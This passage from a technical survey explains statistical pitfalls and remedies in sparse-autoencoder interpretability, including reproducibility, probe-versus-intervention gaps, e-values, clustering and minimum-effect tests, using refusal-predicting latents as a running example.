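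Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in similar form in another run. Latents with a high probability of reappearing carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable latents mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But groups of them covered nearly the same set of directions in every run, even though the individual latents divided up those directions differently each time.

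Unstable latents are therefore not necessarily noise. If several of them predict refusal, a claim about the group may hold in another dictionary even if no claim about a single latent does.

### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that the most important latents were less reproducible than others in seven of ten models. They ranked latents by importance, measured by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no match in a dictionary trained from another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

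The cause is the very large values that some language models produce in a few coordinates, often at particular token positions. These massive activations stretch the data along one direction, which accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the ten models. A dictionary can reproduce that direction with a single latent that points along it, or with several latents that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. TopK training does not favor the single latent, because it limits how many latents are active but not how large their activations are. Each seed then leads to a different set of latents. Removing one of these latents disrupts the cancellation and harms the model's predictions, so they rank as highly important.

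Massive activations also distort the usual measure of a dictionary's quality, the share of variance it explains. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but only 67% of the variance outside the main direction.

Their remedy is to remove the main direction before training the dictionary and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In GPT-2, penalising large activations also raised the share, from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The two Gemma 2 models hardly had the problem, as 87% and 92% of their top latents had a match before any change.

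These results are compatible with those of Gerasimov and colleagues. Across whole dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility, and the reversal affected only the top of the ranking, which is unfortunately where researchers usually look. Ranking latents by their association with refusal labels might avoid the problem. A filter that favours large average activations, like the one in Enkhbayar's study, could make it worse.

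### Reasoning latents that respond to "wait"

A latent can pass every check described so far and still be mislabeled. Several research groups have looked for latents that represent reasoning by comparing text in which a model reasons step by step with ordinary text. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such latents respond to reasoning or only to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

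The researchers used six open models and 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took 1,000 passages of each kind and selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most. In the main experiments, the average difference for these latents ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 standard deviations. With 1,000 passages of each kind, a difference of 0.9 is about 20 standard errors from zero. Selection from 16,384 candidates can't explain a difference that large, and a held-out test would almost certainly confirm the difference.

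Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of the words that activated each latent most into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, depending on the combination, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, 23–66% of the latents showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

For latents that didn't respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each latent detects and write two kinds of counterexample. The first kind were passages without reasoning that should activate the latent, such as a complaint about a noisy coffee machine in the style of someone thinking aloud. These counted if the latent reached at least half of its highest activation on the original reasoning text. The second kind were paraphrases of reasoning that should not activate the latent, and these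 counted if its activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. Ma and colleagues examined 248 latents this way and judged none to be a genuine reasoning latent.

That standard is demanding, because a latent that tracked reasoning well but imperfectly could fail after ten rounds of deliberate attempts to make it err. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many latents or mixed with verbal cues in one. They also give a theoretical reason to expect latents that respond to cues. Reasoning can take many forms, so its representation varies along many directions that each contribute little to any one passage, whereas a word like "wait" is represented along the same direction every time. A training objective that rewards having few active latents tends to keep the recurring direction and discard the others.

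The same doubt applies to latents that predict refusals, because dangerous requests tend to share certain words. A researcher could test this by adding words like "kill" and "bomb" to harmless prompts, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, and rewriting dangerous requests in neutral language. If the latent responded to the words rather than the danger, its coefficient on the original prompts would still be correct, but a monitor built on it would raise false alarms about frozen programs and miss neutrally worded requests for explosives.

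## Does a non-zero coefficient show that the model uses the feature?

A researcher who reports that latent 9,041 matters for refusals could be making any of three claims:

1. The latent predicts refusal.
2. The latent adds information about refusal beyond what the other latents in the regression provide.
3. Editing the latent changes whether the model refuses.

Selection-adjusted intervals address the first two claims. The latent's projection coefficient in a regression on that latent alone is evidence about the first, and its coefficient in a regression that also includes nine other latents is evidence about the second. The third claim is about the effect of an intervention, which researchers measure by rerunning the model with the latent changed. They usually either ablate the latent by setting it to zero or steer the model by adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations.

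The first claim is enough for a monitor that flags dangerous requests, but making a model refuse more often by amplifying a latent requires the third. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a network for particle physics, has separate names for these stages. A latent that correlates with a concept is a "candidate". It becomes a "validated" read-out if it passes tests on separate data and against matched controls, and a "causal" feature only if it also passes tests that edit it.

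### Identical records, different edits

Suppose a model has two activations that are equal on every prompt, and its output always equals their common value. The later layers might output the first activation, the second, or twice the first minus the second. These three possible models produce the same data, so every correlation, p-value and regression coefficient is the same for all of them. But adding 1 to the first activation raises the output by 1 in the first model, by 0 in the second and by 2 in the third.

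Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. Let F(x) be the output when the activations are x, and let v be a direction in which the activations never vary across the prompts. A second model could compute

F(x) + t v·(x − x₁),

where x₁ is the activation vector on one of the prompts and t is any number. The added term is zero on every prompt, so the two models agree on all the records. Moving the activations a distance ε along v (a vector of length 1) changes the second model's output by an extra εt. Since t can be any number, the records are compatible with any effect of this edit, positive or negative. Assuming that the output is smooth doesn't help, because the added term has no curvature.

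The argument applies when the average edit lies at least partly outside the variation in the records. A set of n prompts varies in at most n − 1 directions, while Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 activations per token at each layer. In Guo and colleagues' held-out data, the median steering edit lay more than 99.9% outside the observed variation. That was almost inevitable because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, and it doesn't show that activations on all possible prompts are limited to so few directions. Several thousand prompts might vary in every direction at one token position. Even then, the records determine the output only at the recorded points, and a sufficiently flexible function can pass through all those points with any slope.

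This is a limit on what records can show. A researcher with access can edit the model and compute the gradient, which is the change in output per unit of a very small change in each activation.

### Why a probe mispredicts an edit

A probe's coefficient implies a prediction for an edit, namely the coefficient times the average change that the edit makes in the probe's input. Call this prediction ρ. Guo and colleagues compare it with the first-order effect of the edit,

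τ = E[Δ(H)·g(H)],

where H is the activations on a prompt, Δ(H) is the edit and g(H) is the gradient. Let u be the average edit and ḡ the average gradient. Let v be the change in all the activations that typically accompanies a change of the edit's size in the probe's input. Then

ρ − τ = (ρ − v·ḡ) + (v − u)·ḡ − (τ − u·ḡ).

This is exact, since everything on the right except ρ and τ cancels. Each bracket has its own meaning:

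- **Curvature.** The first term compares the slope that the probe fits across prompts with the model's average local slope. It is zero if the output is linear in the activations.
- **Omitted variables.** The second term arises because other activations usually move together with the probe's input, whereas the edit changes only its own target.
- **Edit-sensitivity covariance.** The last bracket is non-zero when prompts with larger edits are also more or less sensitive to them. This can happen in ablation, where the size of the edit depends on how active the latent was. A steering edit of fixed size has no such term.

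Guo and colleagues give one example of each. The last column of the table adds the average effect of making the whole edit.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe predicts | First-order effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| x₁ and x₂ always equal | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x is 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

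In the second row, the probe reads x₁ and the model reads x₂. When x₁ rises by 1 across prompts, x₂ does too, so v = (1, 1). The edit changes only x₁, so u = (1, 0). The model responds only to x₂, so ḡ = (0, 1). The omitted-variable term is (0, 1)·(0, 1) = 1, which is the whole gap. This is the earlier example of latents A and B, but with a correlation of 1 instead of 0.8.

In the third row, the first-order effect estimated from the gradient is twice the actual effect, while the probe happens to be right. A gradient approximates the effect of very small edits, and setting a latent to zero may not be small.

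The decomposition also shows when the second claim would imply the third. If the regression included every activation the later layers use, and none were an exact combination of the others, the omitted-variable term would vanish. If the later layers were also linear, the curvature term would vanish too, and the coefficient would equal the effect of a fixed edit. Fei and Li's averaged estimator would then come close to measuring an intervention effect. A regression on ten latents at one token position is far from meeting these conditions.

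### How large is the gap in language models?

Guo and colleagues tested four pairings of a language model with a dictionary, each at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the right answer. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and estimated all effects on another 1,755, after removing ten that also appeared in the selection set. Within each task, they compared only prompts with the same answer and the same length, because otherwise a probe would mostly pick up differences between answers.

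| Model | Latent-task pairs | Median size of first-order effect, relative to probe coefficient | Correct sign for ablations, from gradients | Correct sign, from probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The third column is for steering by one unit at the last token. Noisy coefficients could make this ratio small even if the true coefficients equalled the edit effects, so Guo and colleagues simulated that case. The simulated median ratios were typically between 7% and 23%, and all 20,000 simulations for each model gave a larger ratio than the real data. The coefficient and the first-order effect had opposite signs in 22–36% of pairs, but noise explains much of this disagreement, since noise alone would have produced even more. Better evidence that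 a probe's coefficient can have the wrong sign comes from the 141 pairs in which both were significantly different from zero, 27 of which had opposite signs.

In the last two columns, which cover ablations that had some effect, the probes seem to do worse than guessing, mainly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probes read only the last token, and many latents fire only on earlier ones. Ablating such a latent can change the answer, but the probe predicts no change. A zero coefficient at the last token is therefore no evidence that the model ignores a latent elsewhere in the prompt. Probes on activations averaged over the whole prompt mostly avoided this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the first-order effect in 16–54% of cases.

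Gradients were also accurate for small steering steps. For all 380 pairs chosen for their large coefficients, the first-order effect was closer than the coefficient to the measured effect. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. However, these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%. When the steps were five times a latent's maximum activation, the first-order effect was off by more than half its size for 65–74% of the latents that the main selection method picked.

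Guo and colleagues specified the small steering steps and the table's comparisons in advance. They designed the noise simulation, the averaged probes and the larger steps after seeing the aggregate results. In another post hoc analysis, they compared ways of choosing sets of up to ten latents to ablate. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating sets chosen by first-order effect changed the answer on held-out prompts more than ablating sets chosen by correlation. The advantage of first-order effect over their main selection method, which scores latents from recorded activations, was not statistically clear.

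They also chose their illustration post hoc, using a rule that required a result in favour of gradients. Gemma-2-9B assigns probability 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent ranked first for this task raised that probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

### Controlling errors across many edits

Editing a latent is the right way to test the third claim, but Enkhbayar points out that it doesn't solve the problem of multiple testing. Splitting the data solves that problem, as before. The researcher can choose ten latents on the selection half, ablate each one on the 500 estimation prompts, and record how much the probability of a refusal changes on each prompt. The average change is an ordinary mean, so its confidence interval needs no linear model and is unaffected by overlap between latents.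 Gradients are useful in the selection step because one backward pass per prompt gives the first-order effects of all 16,384 latents, whereas ablating each one on 500 prompts would take about 8.2 million runs.

*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026 workshop on hypothesis testing) tests ablations with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number computed from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payoff from betting one dollar against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the e-value is 20 or more at most 5% of the time, by Markov's inequality.

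An e-process is a running e-value that stays valid no matter when the researcher stops. A simple one for refusals would start at 1, and after each prompt the researcher would multiply it by 1 + λd, where d is the drop in refusal probability from ablation and λ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. If the average drop is zero, the expected value stays at 1. If ablation lowers the probability by 0.2 on every prompt and the stake is 0.5, the e-process grows by 10% per prompt and passes 20 after 32 prompts.

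To control the false discovery rate over K latents at level q, Khera uses a procedure called e-BH:

1. Sort the latents by e-value, from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least K/(kq).
3. Report the top k latents.

The proof is short. Every reported latent has an e-value e of at least K/(kq), so 1/k is at most qe/K. Each false discovery adds 1/k to the false share of the list, and therefore at most qe/K. A latent with no effect has an expected e-value of at most 1, so it adds at most q/K to the expected false share. There are at most K such latents, so the total is at most q. Expected values add up however strongly the e-values depend on each other, so the procedure doesn't need the factor of about log p that the combined p-values needed.

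Khera tested 89 candidate latents in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". At a false discovery rate of 5%, the test selected six latents, five of which have published interpretations that fit the task. By the e-BH rule, each must have had an e-value of at least 297. In a synthetic task with known answers, ten runs produced no false discoveries.

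Knockoffs, the synthetic copies that Enkhbayar used, found none of the 89 on the same data when the copies were drawn from a normal distribution. This doesn't mean that the two methods disagree about the six latents, because knockoffs test the second claim rather than the third, and normal copies imitate sparse latents badly. The standard knockoff rule at a 5% target also has to report either nothing or at least 20 latents, because 1 divided by the number reported can't exceed 0.05. If only six latents mattered, it would almost always report nothing.

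### Intervals that allow peeking

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses the same kind of bet to build confidence intervals for intervention effects. The researcher first defines a score between 0 and 1, a population of prompts and a population of edits, then estimates the average score over both populations. For each possible average m, the researcher starts a separate bet at 1 and multiplies it after every run by 1 + λ(score − m), where λ can be negative and can depend on earlier results. A 95% interval contains every m whose bet is still below 20. The probability that the interval ever excludes the true average is at most 5%, so the researcher can check it after each run and stop when the answer is clear.

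A simpler method, which uses only the number of runs and the range of the score, has a margin of

√(log(2/δₙ)/(2n)), with δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²),

where n is the number of runs and δ is the permitted error rate. The δₙ add up to δ, which pays for looking after every run. With 2,000 runs and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for a single look. Betting intervals can be much narrower when scores vary little, and their margin in Asiaee's GPT-2 experiment was about 0.005.

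That experiment used activation patching on the same task as Khera's. The researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, copies in the activations of a few attention heads from the original prompt, and measures how much of the original behaviour returns. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads restored 96–97% of it on average. With betting intervals, 102 to 118 runs were enough to show that each circuit restored at least 90%. The simpler method needed about 1,900 runs to show this for the larger circuits and couldn't show it within 2,000 for the smaller ones.

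The recovery score would be a poor test of whether a component has any effect, because Asiaee clips it to between 0 and 1, which turns harmful effects into zeros. If a patch restored 10% of the behaviour on half of the prompts and made it 10% worse on the rest, its average effect would be zero but its average score would be 5%. A test for refusals should keep the sign of the change, as the e-process above does.

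With Asiaee's intervals, the researcher can also look for failures during the test. Some runs use edits drawn from the original population, and others use edits that seem likely to cause failures. Each score gets a weight equal to the edit's probability in the original population divided by its probability under the mixed sampling. If 30% of the draws come from the targeted edits, no weight exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The weighted intervals still apply to the original population, but targeting doesn't always reduce the number of runs needed. In one test where failures were rare, it raised the number from 64 to 131.

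When scanning many components, Asiaee applies a Bonferroni correction and says the next step is to control the false discovery rate with e-values. With 16,384 latents, the Bonferroni correction raises the betting threshold from 20 to about 328,000. Because the value of a successful bet grows exponentially with the number of prompts, a real effect needs only about four times as many prompts to reach the higher threshold.

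### What the answer depends on

None of these procedures can determine whether the edit was sensible. In the example with two identical activations, adding 1 to the first makes the two differ, which never happens on a real prompt. The effect of zero correctly shows that the later layers do not use the first activation. In a nonlinear network, though, an unnatural combination of activations could trigger behaviour that does not occur in ordinary use. A large effect would then show only that the model can respond to the edit, not that the latent normally drives its refusals.

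Different edits of the same component can also give very different results. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searched for small circuits in the task with Mary and John and measured how much performance was lost when everything outside the circuit was ablated. With circuits of 1,000 connections, setting the ablated parts to constants chosen to minimise the loss made it 62% lower than setting each part to its average, and 88% lower than taking each part's value from another prompt. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) planned 18,480 combinations of ablation type, search method and other settings for the same task in GPT-2 small. One search method failed to run, and more than half of the remaining 15,840 combinations produced no circuit that met the study's threshold.

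Asiaee shows that the severity of the edits matters too. One experiment compared a network that classifies handwritten digits with a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The test swapped some of those units' values between images in both networks and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% when the chance was 50%. Both figures can have valid intervals because they measure agreement under different populations of edits. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several such populations.

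An ablation with no effect is also hard to interpret, because other components may have the same effect as the ablated one. For example, a model might refuse whenever either of two latents fires, and both might fire on every dangerous request. Ablating both would stop the refusals, but ablating one at a time would show no change for either.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied a simple case where the expected effect is known. A single-token latent responds to one word and its variants, so ablating it should make the model less likely to produce that word. For each layer, they compared these latents with randomly chosen ones of similar activation strength from the same dictionary. Ablating the single-token latents lowered the word's score significantly more than ablating the random ones in 178 of 208 combinations of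 model, dictionary and layer, after correction for multiple testing. These tests compare groups of latents, so they don't show that any particular latent has this effect.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether the word kept roughly its old rank among the model's candidate words after the ablation, meaning that its rank number no more than doubled. It did for 96–98% of latents in one family of dictionaries, LlamaScope, and they attribute this to other latents compensating. But they read the ranks at the layer they edited, before later layers could respond, so the result suggests that other latents were already promoting the word or that the ablated latent contributed little. The LlamaScope dictionaries also came from different models than the other dictionaries, so the models could explain part of the contrast.

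Comparing dictionaries within one model is more informative. On Gemma-3-1B, ablation had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with one family of dictionaries and in 18 of 25 with another. Cho and colleagues therefore advise repeating ablation tests whenever the dictionary changes.

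## What would a sound analysis look like in numbers?

The following study and its numbers are invented for illustration. A researcher has a chat model and a dictionary of 16,384 latents, both frozen, and makes 8,000 prompts by filling each of 800 templates in ten ways. For each prompt, the researcher records every latent's value and the log-odds that the model begins its reply with a refusal. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using the model's probabilities instead of sampled answers when the answer doesn't follow a chain of reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, this removes two-thirds of the variance of an average score.

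The analysis has four steps:

1. Split the templates at random, 400 to each half, so that each half has 4,000 prompts.
2. Choose 20 latents on the selection half. Write down the list, the standard deviations of the latents and of the log-odds, and the smallest coefficient that would matter.
3. Regress the log-odds on the 20 latents in the estimation half, using the standard deviations from step 2 as units. A coefficient of 0.15 then means 0.15 standard deviations of log-odds for each standard deviation of the latent.
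4. Compute standard errors that allow for the templates, and widen the intervals to allow for 20 tests.

### The standard error

A rough formula for the standard error of each coefficient is

√(residual variance × variance inflation × clustering factor / number of prompts).

Suppose the 20 latents explain 40% of the variation in the log-odds, which leaves a residual variance of 0.6. Suppose also that the other 19 latents predict half of the variation in any one of them. This doubles the variance of its coefficient, so the variance inflation is 2. The clustering factor is Cameron and Miller's formula for prompts that share a template. With ten prompts per template and within-template correlations whose product is 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 4,000 prompts are therefore worth about 1,080 independent ones, and the standard error is

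√(0.6 × 2 × 3.7 / 4,000) ≈ 0.033.

Ignoring the templates would give 0.017.

A factor of 3.7 is realistic. Miller computed standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, a benchmark of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Treating each question's translations as a cluster made the standard error of the average score 1.88 times as large, which is a variance factor of about 3.5. But the ratio of standard errors was 3.05 on one reading-comprehension benchmark and 1.10 on another, so the researcher has to estimate the effect of clustering from the data.

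The rough formula is useful for planning. For the final analysis, MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, favours the cluster jackknife over the usual clustered sandwich formula. The researcher repeats the regression 400 times, leaving out a different template each time. The variance estimate for a coefficient is then

(399/400) Σ_g (b₍g₎ − b)²,

where b is the coefficient from all 400 templates and b₍g₎ is the coefficient without template g. In simulations, tests based on this estimate were almost always more reliable than those based on the usual formula.

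### Two estimates under four calculations

A Bonferroni correction for 20 latents raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 3.02, so the half-width is about 0.101. Suppose the estimates are 0.15 for latent 9,041 and 0.06 for latent 3,306.

| Calculation | Half-width | Interval for 0.15 | Interval for 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores templates and multiple tests | 0.034 | 0.116 to 0.184 | 0.026 to 0.094 |
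| Corrects only for 20 tests | 0.052 | 0.098 to 0.202 | 0.008 to 0.112 |
| Corrects only for templates | 0.065 | 0.085 to 0.215 | −0.005 to 0.125 |
| Corrects for both | 0.101 | 0.049 to 0.251 | −0.041 to 0.161 |

The estimate of 0.15 differs significantly from zero in every row. The estimate of 0.06 is nearly 3.5 standard errors from zero in the first row and remains significant after the Bonferroni correction in the second, but it is no longer significant once the standard errors account for the templates. A researcher who corrected for multiple testing but forgot the templates would report a finding that the data don't support.

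The intervals in the first row cover the true coefficients only about 69% of the time. If all 20 true coefficients were zero, about six of these intervals would exclude zero on average, compared with one for valid 95% intervals.

The wide interval for latent 3,306 doesn't show that its coefficient is zero. If the true value were 0.06, the fully corrected interval would still include zero about 89% of the time.

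### Which correction for 20 tests?

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) simulated studies with 20 independent outcomes. When no effects were real, uncorrected 5% tests gave at least one false positive in 64% of studies, and Bonferroni reduced this to 4.7%. When three effects were real, and an uncorrected test had an 81% chance of detecting each, uncorrected tests found an average of 2.43 of them, Bonferroni found 1.27, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, found 1.54.

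Benjamini–Hochberg is a reasonable choice for a list of leads to follow up. Bonferroni suits this study better because the researcher wants to publish an interval for each of the 20 named latents and have all the intervals be correct at once. The choice doesn't affect latent 3,306, which fails even an uncorrected test when the standard error is computed correctly.

The correction has to count all 20 latents, including any the researcher leaves out of the paper. The software library *evalci* (2026) enforces a similar rule for comparisons between language models by correcting for every pair, not just the pairs someone wants to report. Splitting makes it unnecessary to correct for all 16,384 latents. That correction would raise the half-width to about 0.156, and even the estimate of 0.15 would no longer be significant.

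Keeping 100 latents instead of 20 would raise the multiplier for multiple testing only from 3.02 to 3.48. Overlap between latents would probably widen the intervals more, since 99 other latents can predict more of a latent's variation than 19 can.

### More prompts or more templates?

The table keeps the other assumptions fixed and changes the size of the estimation half.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts | Corrected half-width |
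|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 0.166 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 1,081 | 0.101 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 | 1,303 | 0.092 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.052 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 10,811 | 0.032 |
| 40,000 | 10 | 400,000 | 108,108 | 0.010 |

Writing 90 more variants of each template would make the intervals only 9% narrower. Using 4,000 templates once each would nearly halve the width of the intervals without adding any prompts. Miller therefore advises researchers to report the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

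There is no agreed minimum number of templates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal approximation when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points. *Cluster-Robust Inference* says standard methods should work well with 500 clusters of 10 to 50 observations, unless something else is wrong. The 400 templates look adequate by these standards, but MacKinnon argues that no simple rule is enough, because reliability also depends on how much the clusters differ.

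This is a particular concern for latents that rarely fire. If a latent is zero on all but 12 of the 400 templates, nearly all the information about its coefficient could come from those 12. MacKinnon suggests checking each cluster's partial leverage. Here each template is a cluster, and its partial leverage is its share of the variation in a latent that the other latents can't predict. The average share is 1/400, or 0.25%, so a 10% share is a warning sign. The researcher can run this check on the selection half and drop latents that depend on a few templates.

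Templates can also be related, for instance if one person wrote 20 of them about weapons. Clustering by template is then too fine, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* reports that this generally leads to far too many false positives. One of its rules of thumb is to compute the standard error at each plausible level of clustering, such as template and topic, and use the largest. If topics are the right clusters, the researcher should also split the data by topic.

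### When nearly everything is significant

Suppose the researcher has 100 times as many templates, as in the last row of the table. The half-width is now 0.010, so an estimate of 0.015 is significant, with an interval from 0.005 to 0.025. If the log-odds of refusal have a standard deviation of 3, a rise of one standard deviation in the latent corresponds to a rise of 0.045 in the log-odds. That would move a predicted 50% chance of refusal to 51%, a difference few people would care about even though it is significant.

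Most of the 20 latents would probably pass such a test. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that variables in large observational datasets often have real but uninteresting correlations, which some researchers call the "crud factor". We therefore learn little by rejecting a value of exactly zero. Projection coefficients are especially prone to this problem because a latent can get a small coefficient from anything it correlates with outside the selected set.

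Patra and Jha show that two trials can have the same p-value but support different conclusions. They imagine two trials of a reading app in a school district that has decided a gain below 0.2 standard deviations isn't worth the cost. One trial has 100 pupils per group and finds a gain of 0.30. The other has 10,000 per group and finds a gain of 0.03. Both have a p-value of 0.034. The first trial's 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the app might or might not be worth buying. The second trial's interval runs from 0.002 to 0.058, so the app has an effect, but it is clearly too small to justify the cost.

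The solution is to choose the smallest effect of interest in advance and test against it instead of zero. An effect passes this minimum-effect test only if its whole confidence interval lies beyond the threshold. Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025), in *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, recommend setting the threshold in ordinary units, because people can judge those more easily than standard deviations. They also recommend basing it on costs and benefits or expert consensus rather than on a general benchmark or effect sizes from earlier studies.

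The researcher might decide that a latent is worth monitoring only if a one-standard-deviation rise goes with an increase in refusals from 50% to at least 55%. That is 0.20 in log-odds, or a coefficient of about 0.067. In the larger study, three estimates would then lead to three different conclusions:

| Estimate | Corrected interval | Compared with zero | Compared with 0.067 |
|---|---|---|---|
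| 0.15 | 0.140 to 0.160 | Positive | Large enough to matter |
| 0.06 | 0.050 to 0.070 | Positive | Undecided |
| 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.025 | Positive | Too small to matter |

The last conclusion comes from an equivalence test, the reverse of a minimum-effect test. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) describes how to use confidence intervals to run such tests on regression coefficients.

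In the original study, the interval for latent 9,041's coefficient runs from 0.049 to 0.251. The coefficient is positive, but the data don't show that it exceeds the threshold of 0.067. A researcher who saw this interval before choosing the threshold could pick 0.04 and declare the latent important. Of the 60 thresholds that Riesthuis and Cribbie found in psychology papers, researchers had set six after the study and given no justification for 17.

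Minimum-effect tests also need more data, because the interval has to exclude a value closer to the estimate. If latent 9,041 has a true coefficient of 0.15, the original study has a 93% chance of showing it is above zero, but only a 30% chance of showing it is above 0.067. For an 80% chance, the study would need about 295 estimation templates for the first claim and 960 for the second. The researcher should therefore choose the threshold before deciding how many templates to collect.

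### What the researcher can claim

Patra and Jha argue that a result supports a claim only if the claim, the design of the study and the guarantee of the method all match. The original study would justify this sentence:

> Latent 9,041 has a positive coefficient (0.15, interval 0.05 to 0.25) in the best linear approximation of the log-odds of refusal by the 20 latents in our list. This result is for model M and dictionary D, over prompts from the source that supplied our 800 templates. The procedure we used gives at least one wrong interval among the 20 in about 5% of repeated samples.

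Each qualification in that sentence is necessary because changing the model, the dictionary, the mix of prompts or the list of 20 latents could change the result. The source of the templates should also be described. If three colleagues wrote them all, the result applies to prompts they might have written, which may differ from what users send. The 5% refers to repeated samples of estimation templates with the 20 latents held fixed, not to the chance that this particular interval is wrong.

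The study would not justify this shorter sentence:

> Latent 9,041, the explosives latent, is one of the 20 main features that make language models refuse dangerous requests.

The name "explosives" needs its own test on new prompts. "The 20 main features" would be accurate only if the selection step missed nothing important and all 20 coefficients were large, but even latent 9,041 hasn't passed the test against 0.067. The researcher studied one model, so "language models" is too broad. "Make" is a causal claim, which the researcher could test by ablating the latent on new prompts.
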